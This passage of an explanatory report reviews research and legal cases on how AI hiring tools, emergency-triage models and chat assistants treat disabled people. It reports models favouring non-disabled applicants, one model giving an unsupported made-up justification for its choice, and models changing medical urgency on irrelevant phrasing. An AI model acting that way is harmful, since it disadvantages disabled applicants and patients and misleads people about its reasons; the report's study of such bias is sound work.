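Many employers ask applicants about disability on a separate form, often to monitor diversity. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested what happens if a language model sees the answer. They asked each model to choose one of three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One candidate had disclosed a current or past disability, one had said he had never had one, and one had declined to answer.

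The researchers used 320 first names and 16 occupations, from cashier to software developer, in which disabled and non-disabled people have similar employment rates. They randomized the order of the candidates and worded the instruction three ways. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are all small and have since been superseded.

Every model chose the candidate without a disability most often, and the pattern held in every occupation. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the choices were from an even three-way split, ranged from about 47,000 to 128,000. With about 102,000 samples, even a trivial preference would be statistically significant, but a small preference couldn't produce values that high.

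Declining to say whether they had a disability didn't reliably protect applicants. Llama and Mistral more often picked the candidate who declined than the one who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o mini did the reverse. A non-disabled applicant who declined for privacy could therefore lose out too. Mistral's explanation for one choice was that the non-disabled candidate had "built a career without needing accommodations", but nothing in the profile supported this.

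The forced choice probably exaggerates the effect on real applicants. When three candidates are identical, even a slight preference can decide the outcome every time. Real candidates differ in experience and skill, so the same preference might change only the close decisions. A better test would measure how much extra experience a disabled candidate needs before the model picks her half the time.

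This is also the easiest problem in hiring to fix, because a model that ranks candidates doesn't need the monitoring form and the employer can keep it out of the prompt. Kamruzzaman and Kim don't show that any employer has included it in a prompt, but their result is a good reason to check which fields an applicant-tracking system sends to its model.

### The jobs a chatbot suggests

A language model can also affect someone's job prospects before she applies, if she or her doctor asks it what work would suit her. In *Generating Job Recommendations for People With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder*, Lange, Koutsouleris and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 the hospital discharge summaries of 450 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 50 patients whose main diagnosis wasn't psychiatric, all aged between 18 and 40. Each model acted as a career counsellor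 and suggested one job, three times per patient.

| Model | Commonest suggestions, schizophrenia group | Commonest suggestions, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Data entry clerk (37.0%), library assistant (17.6%) | Medical secretary (47.3%), remote customer service (16.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Technical library assistant (21.7%), peer support specialist (14.1%) | Remote customer service (27.3%), remote or hybrid customer service (14.0%) |

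Both models usually proposed quiet, structured work with little social contact for the people with schizophrenia. They rarely used a patient's education or experience, even when the summary mentioned legal training. But in trials of individual placement and support, a programme that helps people with severe mental illness into ordinary jobs, about 50% to 65% of participants got one, compared with 15% to 25% of people receiving standard services. A diagnosis of schizophrenia is therefore a poor reason to rule out most occupations.

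The suggestions for the comparison group were just as repetitive, so a narrow range of jobs isn't by itself evidence of bias about schizophrenia. The kinds of job did differ, with customer service for the comparison group and shelving library books for the schizophrenia group, which fits an assumption that people with schizophrenia should avoid the public. But 64% of the comparison group were women, compared with 31% of the schizophrenia group, and the models also seemed to stereotype by sex. Changing only the diagnosis in each summary would separate the effect of diagnosis from that of sex.

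The task encouraged caution because discharge summaries describe what is wrong with a patient and seldom what she wants to do, and the prompt asked for a single job that took account of possible accommodation needs. When the researchers told Gemini to vary its suggestions across patients, library assistant rose to 47.7% of its suggestions. That isn't surprising, since each patient was a separate request and the model had no access to its suggestions for the others. Asking for a shortlist that includes one ambitious option, as Lange and colleagues propose, would be a fairer test. Newer models have replaced both of the ones they used.

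### Tests and recorded interviews

Keeping disability out of the data doesn't protect disabled applicants when a test measures something their disability affects. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a *Complaint of Discrimination* against the software company Intuit and the interview company HireVue on behalf of a Deaf Pawnee woman known as D.K.

D.K., who speaks English with a deaf accent, applied for a manager's post at Intuit in 2024. She had worked for the company every tax season since late 2019, had earned a bonus each year, and was helping to lead a team of about 400. Intuit asked her to do a recorded interview on HireVue's platform, which plays questions to applicants and films their answers. The platform can also transcribe the answers, use a language model to interpret the text, and score it for each skill the job needs.

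According to the complaint, D.K. asked for a human captioner because she knew that parts of the interview had no subtitles. Intuit replied that she could turn subtitles on. When she started the interview, she found no such option and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her, and a later email included advice to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening". In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she called that comment "deeply offensive" and said she felt the system had failed to assess her fairly.

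The companies deny all of it. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, no speech recogniser lowered D.K.'s score, and that part of the complaint fails. The complaint doesn't prove that software scored her. That claim is an inference from the platform's known features and the generic wording of the email, though the complaint also cites a study in which several recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

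The allegation about captions doesn't depend on AI. It would stand even if a person had watched the whole recording, and so would an older incident in the complaint. Intuit had used software to measure how closely its staff followed a script on customer calls, and D.K. scored lower than she should have. She and her manager worked out that the software was failing to recognise her words and so reporting that she had left the script. Intuit allegedly moved her to text chat instead of correcting the measure. If that account is accurate, it is the clearest misreading in the case.

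The complaint went to Colorado's civil rights agency and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. Public Justice, one of the groups representing the complainant, lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*.

A test can exclude people even when it measures what its maker intended. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" sold by Criteria Corporation. Applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU says this closely resembles clinical tests for autism, so an autistic applicant may fail even if she could do the job well. The ACLU gives no pass rates for autistic people. It is easy to argue against using Emotify for a warehouse job, but an employer hiring counsellors could argue that reading faces is part of the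 work.

Glazko and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2023 study of 400,000 real applicants. The applicants had taken a scored interactive assessment that its developers had adjusted to reduce unfair differences between groups. The researchers compared applicants who used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who didn't, and found that the adjustments had worked. That is encouraging for people who ask for an accommodation, but the comparison group would have included anyone with dyslexia who didn't disclose it, and the study has no bearing on speech. Glazko and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Nugent and colleagues explored disabled job seekers' concerns about AI in hiring and found that many parts of the process, including CV screening, can penalise disabled candidates unfairly.

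Researchers could test a system that scores recorded interviews by having people with dysarthria, people who stutter, deaf speakers and typical speakers record the same scripted answers. Because the words are identical, a consistent difference in scores between groups must come from how the system handles the speakers' voices, pace or appearance. The researchers would then replace the automatic transcripts with correct ones and rescore the recordings. Any reduction in the difference would be due to transcription errors, and the rest would come from how the system scores the sound or picture. Scripted answers would miss the pauses of someone with aphasia who is searching for a word, so people with aphasia would need to answer freely, and experts would need to mark the content of their answers.

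### Human recruiters and the case for AI

People who screen applicants without AI are often biased too. In the field experiment by Ameri and colleagues, employers gave 26% fewer positive responses to cover letters that disclosed a disability. Some employers exclude disabled people openly. Law360's *Retailer Rejected Deaf Warehouse Applicant, EEOC Says* describes a lawsuit alleging that a discount retailer rejected a deaf applicant for four warehouse jobs in Texas because it required workers to be able to hear.

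These results don't show whether people or models mark down disabled applicants more. Each employer in the field experiment judged a single application, whereas GPT-4 had to choose between two versions of one CV, so the figures of 26% and 15 out of 60 can't be compared directly. A fair comparison would give recruiters and models the same pairs of CVs, without telling the recruiters what the study was about.

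The best argument for using AI in hiring is that an employer can test it first. A model can rank 10,000 pairs of CVs overnight, which no hiring manager could do, and any correction to the model then applies to every later decision. *Supporting employers to recruit disabled people and people with health conditions* (2026), a UK government review by the Institute for Employment Studies, lists AI prompts among the practices that can reduce recruiting managers' bias against disabled candidates. It rates the evidence for these practices as moderate or high in quality, but finds no evidence that they lead to more disabled people getting jobs. Its core evidence was only 15 studies of at least moderate quality, and these covered all methods, not only AI.

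A fault in a popular hiring product can affect more applicants than a prejudiced manager at one employer, because it reaches everyone who applies through the product. Applicants can't avoid it by trying another company that uses the same software. Having a person make the final decision may not help much. Glazko and colleagues cite research in which experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI still tended to accept its recommendations when they were inconsistent.

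### Why equal pass rates can hide a breach

Most discrimination law that applies to hiring software is about groups. For example, an employer can breach Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, by using a test that disproportionately excludes one group without a good enough reason. To spot this, American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a group's pass rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most successful group's.

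The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) also gives employers duties towards individual applicants. They must provide reasonable accommodations during the application process, such as captions or extra time, and must choose and run tests so that the results reflect an applicant's skills and not her impairment. They may not use a test that screens out a disabled person unless it is relevant to the job and necessary. They also may not ask about disability before making a conditional offer, and the ACLU argues that Emotify breaks this rule because its questions are so close to those in a diagnostic test.

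Comparing pass rates can fail to reveal a breach. Suppose 405 of 900 non-disabled applicants (45%) and 42 of 100 disabled applicants (42%) pass a recorded interview. The disabled group's pass rate is 93% of the other group's, well above four-fifths. But four of the disabled applicants are deaf, got spoken questions without captions, and failed. With captions, perhaps two of them would have passed, which would raise the disabled group's rate to 44%. The audit result would barely change, though all four may have a valid legal claim.

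Reporting deaf applicants' results separately wouldn't settle whether the system marks them down. If four applicants each have a 45% chance of passing, all four will fail about 9% of the time by chance. The employer would learn more by opening the interview to see whether it has captions.

Some breaches involve only one person, so pass rates would not reveal them. Romero (2026), in *EEOC alleges UPS ghosted deaf applicant who needed an interpreter*, reports a case in which the interpreter did not show up for a deaf man's orientation.

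One weakness of the duty to accommodate is that the applicant generally has to ask. Intuit's invitation to D.K. gave an address for "technical support" and didn't mention accommodations, according to the complaint. She knew how to request captions because she already worked there, but she was afraid that asking to skip the automated interview would hurt her chances. An outside applicant might not have known that she could ask for accommodations.

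### The law in December 2026

In the United States, the EEOC removed its guidance on AI and discrimination after President Trump's executive orders on AI in early 2025, but HR Dive reports that the ADA still applies and that employers can be liable for tools they buy. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency filed 34 lawsuits under the ADA in the 2025 fiscal year, including one for a worker whose employer wouldn't let her use a screen reader.

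Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut can't use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Those audits compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity but not by disability, so an employer could pass one even if no deaf person can follow its interview.

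Since January 2026, most Ontario employers with at least 25 staff have had to say in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen or assess applicants (Canadian HR Reporter, *Does your hiring AI comply with accessibility law, not just privacy law?*, 2026). Employers must also tell applicants that accommodation is available and provide it up to the point of undue hardship. A Canadian national standard for accessible AI, published in December 2025, covers how organisations buy and monitor AI systems, but it is voluntary.

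The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. An amendment, described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), postponed those duties for recruitment until December 2, 2027. A directive from 2000 already requires EU employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, whether or not they use AI.

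*Mobley v. Workday* may become the first large test of these questions in an American court. The law firm Duane Morris says the case went ahead on claims of unequal impact by race, age and disability. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective action covering only age. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

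The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes, including one for disability. In its reply of November 10, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject, and that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features. It adds that the applicants' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had used one of these features and nearly 500 that hadn't.

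That last point is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A tool could halve someone's chances and her list of rejections would look much the same. It would be more useful to compare how often disabled and other applicants got through with the features on and with them off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data Workday handed over didn't include it. Records of disability are likely to be at least as patchy. The judge will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

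## Do triage models get disabled patients wrong?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether triage models give disabled patients the wrong priority. The nearest studies reword patients' messages, or add a phrase about, say, a psychiatric history to a child's record, and check whether a model's advice changes. It often does, but toward more care in some studies and less in others. The evidence that doctors and nurses misjudge disabled patients is more direct, though it comes mainly from interviews and single cases.

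### Five levels of urgency

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. American emergency departments most commonly use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) summarises the levels as follows.

| Level | Patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs life-saving treatment immediately |
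| 2 | Is at high risk, has an altered mental state, or is in severe pain or distress |
| 3 | Is stable and will probably need two or more resources |
| 4 | Is stable and will probably need one resource |
| 5 | Is stable and will probably need none |

The first two triage levels depend on how much danger the patient is in, and the other three mostly on how many resources she will need, such as blood tests, scans and fluids through a drip. Undertriage gives a patient a less urgent level than her condition calls for, and overtriage gives her a more urgent one. Undertriage is usually more dangerous for the patient, while overtriage takes staff and beds from other people.

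A triage model receives roughly the information a nurse has (the main complaint, the vital signs and perhaps some medical history) and outputs a triage level. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that GPT-4o matched the nurse's level for 57% of 1,000 real patients. Giving it 40 similar past cases with each request raised that to 68%. On the tidy practice cases in the ESI handbook, it scored 79% without examples and 82% with them. Real notes are often incomplete, and some of the disagreements may be the nurse's error.

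### When a known disability hides a new illness

Diagnostic overshadowing happens when a clinician blames a new symptom on a patient's known disability and so misses another illness. For example, when a man with an intellectual disability starts hitting his own jaw, his doctor may assume the disability is the cause and not look for an infected tooth. *Diagnostic overshadowing*, a 2022 analysis of the concept, restricts the term to physical symptoms that clinicians blame on mental illness. *Narcolepsy-like presentations in intellectual disability with comorbid epilepsy and obstructive sleep apnea* (2026) applies it to intellectual disability as well, and says that a detailed history from relatives or carers can correct earlier misdiagnoses.

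For *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process of Patients* (2014), Shefer, Henderson and colleagues interviewed 18 doctors and 21 nurses who worked in emergency departments or psychiatric liaison teams at four British hospitals. The staff described cases in which a patient's mental illness, or something related to it, had led to a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment. The evidence is fairly convincing because clinicians volunteered these cases about their own departments, but interviews can't show how often this happens.

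A case from a Spanish hospital shows how overshadowing could affect triage. *Barking dogs seldom bite?* (Gonçalves Cerejeira, Burón and colleagues, 2021) describes a 57-year-old man who arrived disoriented and with confused speech. He had an earlier diagnosis of factitious disorder, in which a person fakes or causes symptoms. Staff misdiagnosed him, and the report attributes this to the stigma of the earlier diagnosis. New confusion normally points to triage level 2, but a nurse who thinks the patient is pretending might choose a lower priority.

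A model trained on nurses' decisions can learn their biases. If nurses have often given confused patients with a psychiatric diagnosis a low priority, copying them will reduce the model's training error, whether or not the nurses were right. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) deliberately trains a model to imitate recorded triage decisions, then changes the patient's sex to look for bias in those decisions, a method that would also work for disability.

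Triage models could also go wrong for reasons other than overshadowing. Dalal and colleagues note that large datasets may underrepresent people who live in institutions or group homes, or who have complex communication needs, so a model may have few examples of how they look when ill. A long medical history might also make a model less accurate. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) added irrelevant statements to exam-style medical questions, including mentions of unrelated health conditions, and accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. Extra medical training didn't fix this. People with several impairments often have records full of conditions unrelated to their current complaint, so the same problem could arise in triage, though answering exam questions is a rather different task.

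### What fairness researchers have examined

Fairness research on clinical AI has concentrated on groups other than disabled people. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covered 467 papers. Race or ethnicity appeared in 55.9% of them, sex or gender in 51.6% and age in 30.2%. The review's description of the other attributes studied doesn't mention disability. The closest are "health condition", which is much broader, and intelligence quotient, which appeared in one paper. Physical medicine and rehabilitation, the specialty that treats many disabled people, had fewer than five papers.

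Research on triage has the same gap. Lee and colleagues gave each patient every combination of two sexes and six racial categories, and *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audited models for gender bias. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026) discusses bias by age, language and ethnicity. The closest hospital study that Dalal and colleagues cite examined bias in predictions of how long people with learning disabilities will stay. Such predictions help managers plan beds, but they don't show whether those people waited too long to be seen.

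### Typing errors, odd spacing and tone

Some disabilities affect how a patient writes to a clinic. A tremor can cause wrong letters and extra spaces, and someone using an eye-controlled keyboard may leave out capitals to save effort. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether such details change a model's medical advice. They took about 200 messages, some from Reddit and some written for invented cancer patients, and rewrote each in nine ways without meaning to change the medical facts. GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered the messages. The smaller Llama model read all the answers, including its own, and recorded whether each told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral.

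A language model can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers also asked each model the original question again. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the advice about managing at home changed after a rewrite than after this repeat.

| Rewrite | Any change | Change towards managing at home | Mistaken change towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
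| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The last column covers only the messages for which clinicians had supplied a correct answer, so its figures can be higher than those in the column before it. Typing errors clearly made the advice less stable, but the evidence that they pushed patients towards staying at home is weak. Lower case and colourful language had a clearer effect. In a separate test on 1,333 clinical cases, typing errors also reduced the models' diagnostic accuracy by about seven points.

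No disabled person wrote any of these messages. A program inserted the typing errors and extra spaces, which the researchers meant to represent people with less technical skill or limited English. Real errors could do more damage because they can change the medical content as well as the style. For example, someone with aphasia may leave "chest" out of "chest pain".

In a follow-up benchmark, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with practising physicians. It used 6,232 scenarios built from 1,954 cases, and ten physicians gave 7,356 judgements on a subset of them. Each scenario came with the same three questions about home care, a visit and medical resources. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who read the original version. The rewrites changed or removed the patient's gender, or altered the tone. The tone changes were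 small. For example, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models, scoring 91.7% on the original cases, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Its accuracy fell by 10.11 points when the researchers rewrote patients' messages in a colourful tone. They changed the tone only in two collections of messages, which were slightly harder than the other cases, but this explains little of the fall because GPT-4o had scored about 90% on those two collections before the rewrite.

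Physicians' accuracy on the same two collections also dropped, by roughly five points. Some of that drop comes from the method, since their own votes had helped set the correct answers for the original versions. The rewrites may also have changed how serious a few cases seemed. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o then lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while physicians gained 0.8. The models still lost accuracy under this stricter comparison, but GPT-4o's loss was much smaller than the 10-point figure. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

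The two studies found shifts in different directions. In the 2025 study, rewrites shifted recommendations towards managing at home. In the 2026 benchmark, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting often strengthened that tendency. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also found that models leaned towards care. They almost never recommended managing at home, while human readers often did. Those readers were 36 medical students, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how models differ from experienced doctors.

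Different measurements may account for some of the disagreement. The 2025 measure of reduced care counts only changes toward less care, so it could rise even if other patients were getting more care than before. The models also wrote free replies in that study but answered yes or no in the later one. The 2025 paper says that it aimed to show that advice changes, not that any particular change will happen reliably. A clinic therefore can't assume that unusual writing will make a model too cautious or too relaxed, and would have to test its own model with its own questions.

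### Adding a phrase to a child's record

The October 2026 audit by Aljohani and colleagues comes closer to disability. They gave ten open models the records of 352 children from an emergency department and asked for an ESI level. They then added one phrase about the child's background and asked again. The shift is

ΔESI = level with the phrase − level without it

Level 5 is the least urgent, so a move from 3 to 4 is an undertriage shift of +1, and a move from 3 to 2 is an overtriage shift of −1. The models were instructed to ignore most background information, including psychiatric history and how well the patient understood the condition.

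Across all the phrases, Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, changed the triage level it assigned in 16.02% of comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned it on about 117,000 triage cases with levels assigned by nurses, the rate fell to 5.27%. Larger and medical models often changed the level more frequently. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 40.75% of comparisons, and MedGemma-27B-IT in 41.18%. The researchers left out one model because its answers to the same record varied so much.

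Two of the background items relate to disability. One was a limited ability to describe symptoms or understand instructions, and the other was a psychiatric diagnosis with a past stay in a psychiatric hospital. The table shows the published percentages converted into numbers of children out of 352.

| Phrase added | Qwen2.5-7B: less urgent | Qwen2.5-7B: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
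|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited ability to describe symptoms or understand instructions | 16 | 27 | 5 | 5 |
| Clear understanding of the condition | 65 | 4 | 17 | 3 |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and hospital stay | 6 | 50 | 12 | 17 |
| No psychiatric history | 36 | 9 | 24 | 3 |

A psychiatric history led the untuned model to raise the urgency for 50 children and lower it for six, the opposite of what overshadowing would predict. Triage staff can also overestimate urgency. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,564 visits for behavioural health and found that staff had overtriaged 57% and undertriaged 8%. But those children came for behavioural health, and overshadowing concerns people who come for something else.

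The reassuring phrases also had an effect. Adding that a patient clearly understood the condition made the untuned model lower the urgency for 65 children, though their illness had not changed. A hospital that looked only at the first and third rows might conclude that the model was reacting to disability, when it was partly reacting to the presence of any added phrase.

These results don't show that the model treats disabled children well. The test measures each shift from the model's own first answer, which may have been wrong. It included no phrase for cerebral palsy, deafness, autism or intellectual disability, and the researchers had chosen records with fairly complete information. A child who can't describe her symptoms is likely to have a less complete record. Fine-tuning made the model more consistent, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also have passed on the nurses' biases.

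### When the right answer changes

An audit like this counts an unchanged triage level as a success. That makes sense for insurance status or race, but a disability can change how dangerous a symptom is, what counts as a normal vital sign, or how pain shows. Someone who can't feel her abdomen may have appendicitis without reporting pain there. A man who doesn't speak may show pain only by refusing food, so a nurse can learn very little from "no complaint of pain" in his record.

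Suppose a man comes in with a pounding headache, a flushed face and a blood pressure of 150/90. He is alert and rates the pain as moderate. For most people this would not be an emergency, and a nurse might choose level 4. But suppose he also has a spinal cord injury in his neck and his usual blood pressure is 95/60. People with injuries that high can develop autonomic dysreflexia, in which even a blocked catheter can make blood pressure rise suddenly. This can cause a stroke, so he belongs in level 2. A model that assigns level 4 whether or not the injury is mentioned undertriages him by two levels, but its shift is zero, the best possible score in the audit.

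In another case, a 58-year-old man is sweating and has had crushing chest pain for half an hour. He belongs in triage level 2, even if his record adds that he has schizophrenia, because that diagnosis doesn't make a heart attack less likely. A model that moves him to level 3 when the diagnosis is added has reproduced diagnostic overshadowing.

If a test includes both men, doctors need to agree on the right triage level for each version before testers run any model on it. The testers can then compare the model's level with the correct one and count undertriage and overtriage separately. Some of the doctors should know the disability well, since a general emergency doctor may rarely see dysreflexia.

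Telling a model to ignore background information could make the first case worse. The audit's instructions let the model use such information only if it directly changes the urgency and the record explicitly says so. A note that lists the spinal injury without explaining its significance might not qualify. The vital signs alone would also mislead the model unless the note gives the man's usual blood pressure.

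Models seem able to use a comparison with a patient's usual state when the record includes one. When Aljohani and colleagues added the finding "new confusion or disorientation compared with baseline" to the children's records, the fine-tuned model chose a more urgent level in 89% of cases. For a patient with dementia or an intellectual disability, the most important fact in the note may come from a relative who can say "he isn't normally like this." A triage form could ask how the patient differs from their usual state.

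Written cases would still not show how many disabled patients a model undertriages in practice. To measure that, a hospital could run the model on past records and check whether it gave disabled patients who turned out to be seriously ill a lower priority than equally ill patients without a disability. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) evaluated language models on 39,375 patients from one university hospital, so a large test is feasible, but it would be harder to identify which patients were disabled.

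### Formulas that decide how much care people get

Governments and insurers also use software to decide how much care a person receives over months or years. The best-documented harm to disabled people comes from simpler formulas than today's AI models. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) should get. The state then switched to an algorithm that used the answers to an assessment to put each person in a category with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, an error that mostly lowered people's hours. In 2018, a judge stopped Arkansas from using the system because the state had not given the public proper notice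 of the change.

In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities sued over a formula that set their care budgets. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process. Both cases show that a formula can seriously harm disabled people, but neither provides an error rate for the AI models that hospitals might use now.

The choice of what to predict can also bias a model's scores. Aljohani and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a widely used algorithm that picked patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients because the health system had spent less on them. The same could happen to a disabled woman who has gone without care because her local clinic has no accessible examination table. High past spending might raise other disabled people's scores,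 so the overall effect could be to raise or lower scores for disabled patients.

### The US rule on decision tools

US regulations already forbid some of this. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and since 2024 its rules have covered what they call patient care decision support tools. As they stood in the online federal regulations (eCFR) in July 2026, the rules ban disability discrimination through the use of these tools. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use "input variables or factors" that measure disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

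Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the rule covers software and paper triage flowcharts, as well as tools that help decide eligibility for care or medical necessity. Providers had until May 1, 2025 to comply with the requirements for decision tools, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024).

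The duty to search for risky tools, however, applies only to tools with inputs that measure disability, and a model that reads a patient's message may have no such input. If the model gives worse advice because of typing errors caused by a tremor, a provider looking for a field marked "disability" won't find one. The general ban would still apply, but someone would first have to notice the pattern. A patient who asks a consumer chatbot at home may have no protection under this rule, because the company behind it may not receive federal health funding.

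The same regulations also require clinics to communicate with each disabled patient as effectively as with other people, and to make reasonable changes to procedures where needed to avoid discrimination. A clinic whose triage chatbot can't follow a patient's speech or writing could therefore have to offer her another route, such as a nurse. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also says in a letter that it has updated its rules under Section 504, an older disability law, to cover medical treatment.

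Enforcement of the ban on disability discrimination through decision tools is less certain than its wording. The American College of Radiology reported before the 2025 deadline that policy priorities were changing and that several online compliance guides had disappeared. In October 2026, KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* described a new HHS rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to establish discrimination under Title VI. That law doesn't cover disability, so the change doesn't by itself repeal the ban. But if HHS took the same approach to disability, unequal error rates alone would no longer be enough to prove a case, and there is rarely evidence that anyone intended a triage model to harm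 disabled patients.

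## How do chat assistants treat people who disclose a disability or write atypically?

Chat assistants often give more cautious advice to users who say they are autistic, and they cover some disabilities much more thoroughly than others. The evidence for the shift in advice is fairly strong, but it comes from tests that made models choose between two options, and all six models in the main study are old. The evidence on atypical writing is weaker. Misspellings make language models less accurate, but the results below are for misspellings in general, not for messages from people with dyslexia or aphasia. Disabled users also report benefits from assistants, including from how answers change after they disclose a disability.

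### Stories about disabled people

In *I wouldn't say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues asked 56 disabled adults to judge how a chatbot talked about disability. The participants met online in 19 small groups. A moderator typed a request such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities doing their job", and the group discussed the reply and decided what to type next.

The participants objected to subtle problems in the replies, such as stories that treat a disabled person as an inspiration or have a non-disabled person rescue them, but rarely called the replies offensive or toxic. Many blamed the training data and wanted developers to add material that portrays disability positively. A toxicity classifier would probably miss most of these problems, just as several classifiers missed polite prejudice in the invented hiring conversations.

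The focus groups show which faults disabled people notice, but not how often those faults occur. Only two participants were deaf and one was non-verbal, so the study may have missed the faults that matter most to deaf or non-verbal people. Newer models have long since replaced the chatbot.

A larger study, *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* by Coffey, Krahn and colleagues (*Disability and Health Journal*, May 2026), has since counted such patterns for intellectual disability. The researchers had five models write 25,000 short stories about everyday situations, according to Special Olympics' *Is AI Fair?* (2026). Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* reports that half the stories were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis. The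 characters crossed a street, for example, or went to a shop or a job. GPT-4 Turbo then checked the stories for signs of bias.

All five models portrayed people with intellectual disabilities as more dependent, childlike and in need of supervision. The characters were often younger, and the stories presented them as inspiring even for doing ordinary things. In some cases, a paternalistic tone was more than 100 times as likely as in the comparison stories. A ratio can be this large when the tone is very rare in the comparison group. If one in 1,000 comparison stories and one in ten stories about intellectual disability were paternalistic, the ratio would be 100, although 90% of the stories about intellectual disability would not be paternalistic.

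GPT-4 Turbo scored the stories and was also one of the five models that wrote them. If it associates intellectual disability with dependence, it might rate a story as showing dependence when a person would consider it neutral. The researchers could check this by deleting the mention of disability from the stories and having the model score them again, and by asking people with intellectual disabilities to score a sample.

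Many people with intellectual disabilities get help, so a story in which someone gets help isn't necessarily wrong. Renee Manfredi, an athlete from Hawaii, told Special Olympics, "Yes, I may need more support, but I am also more than that." The bias is in the pattern across thousands of stories, so a reader of a single story could easily miss it.

The same pattern could affect the services a person gets. *The Ethical Algorithm* describes asking an AI model for ideas for a planning meeting. The model suggested acting classes, an open mic night and a community arts programme. When the request also included assessment data, a diagnosis of cerebral palsy and the use of a wheelchair, the suggestions turned to safeguards, care and staffing. *The Ethical Algorithm* attributes the change to the diagnosis and the wheelchair, but the assessment data could also explain it, because assessments tend to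 list what a person needs help with.

### Advice to people who say they are autistic

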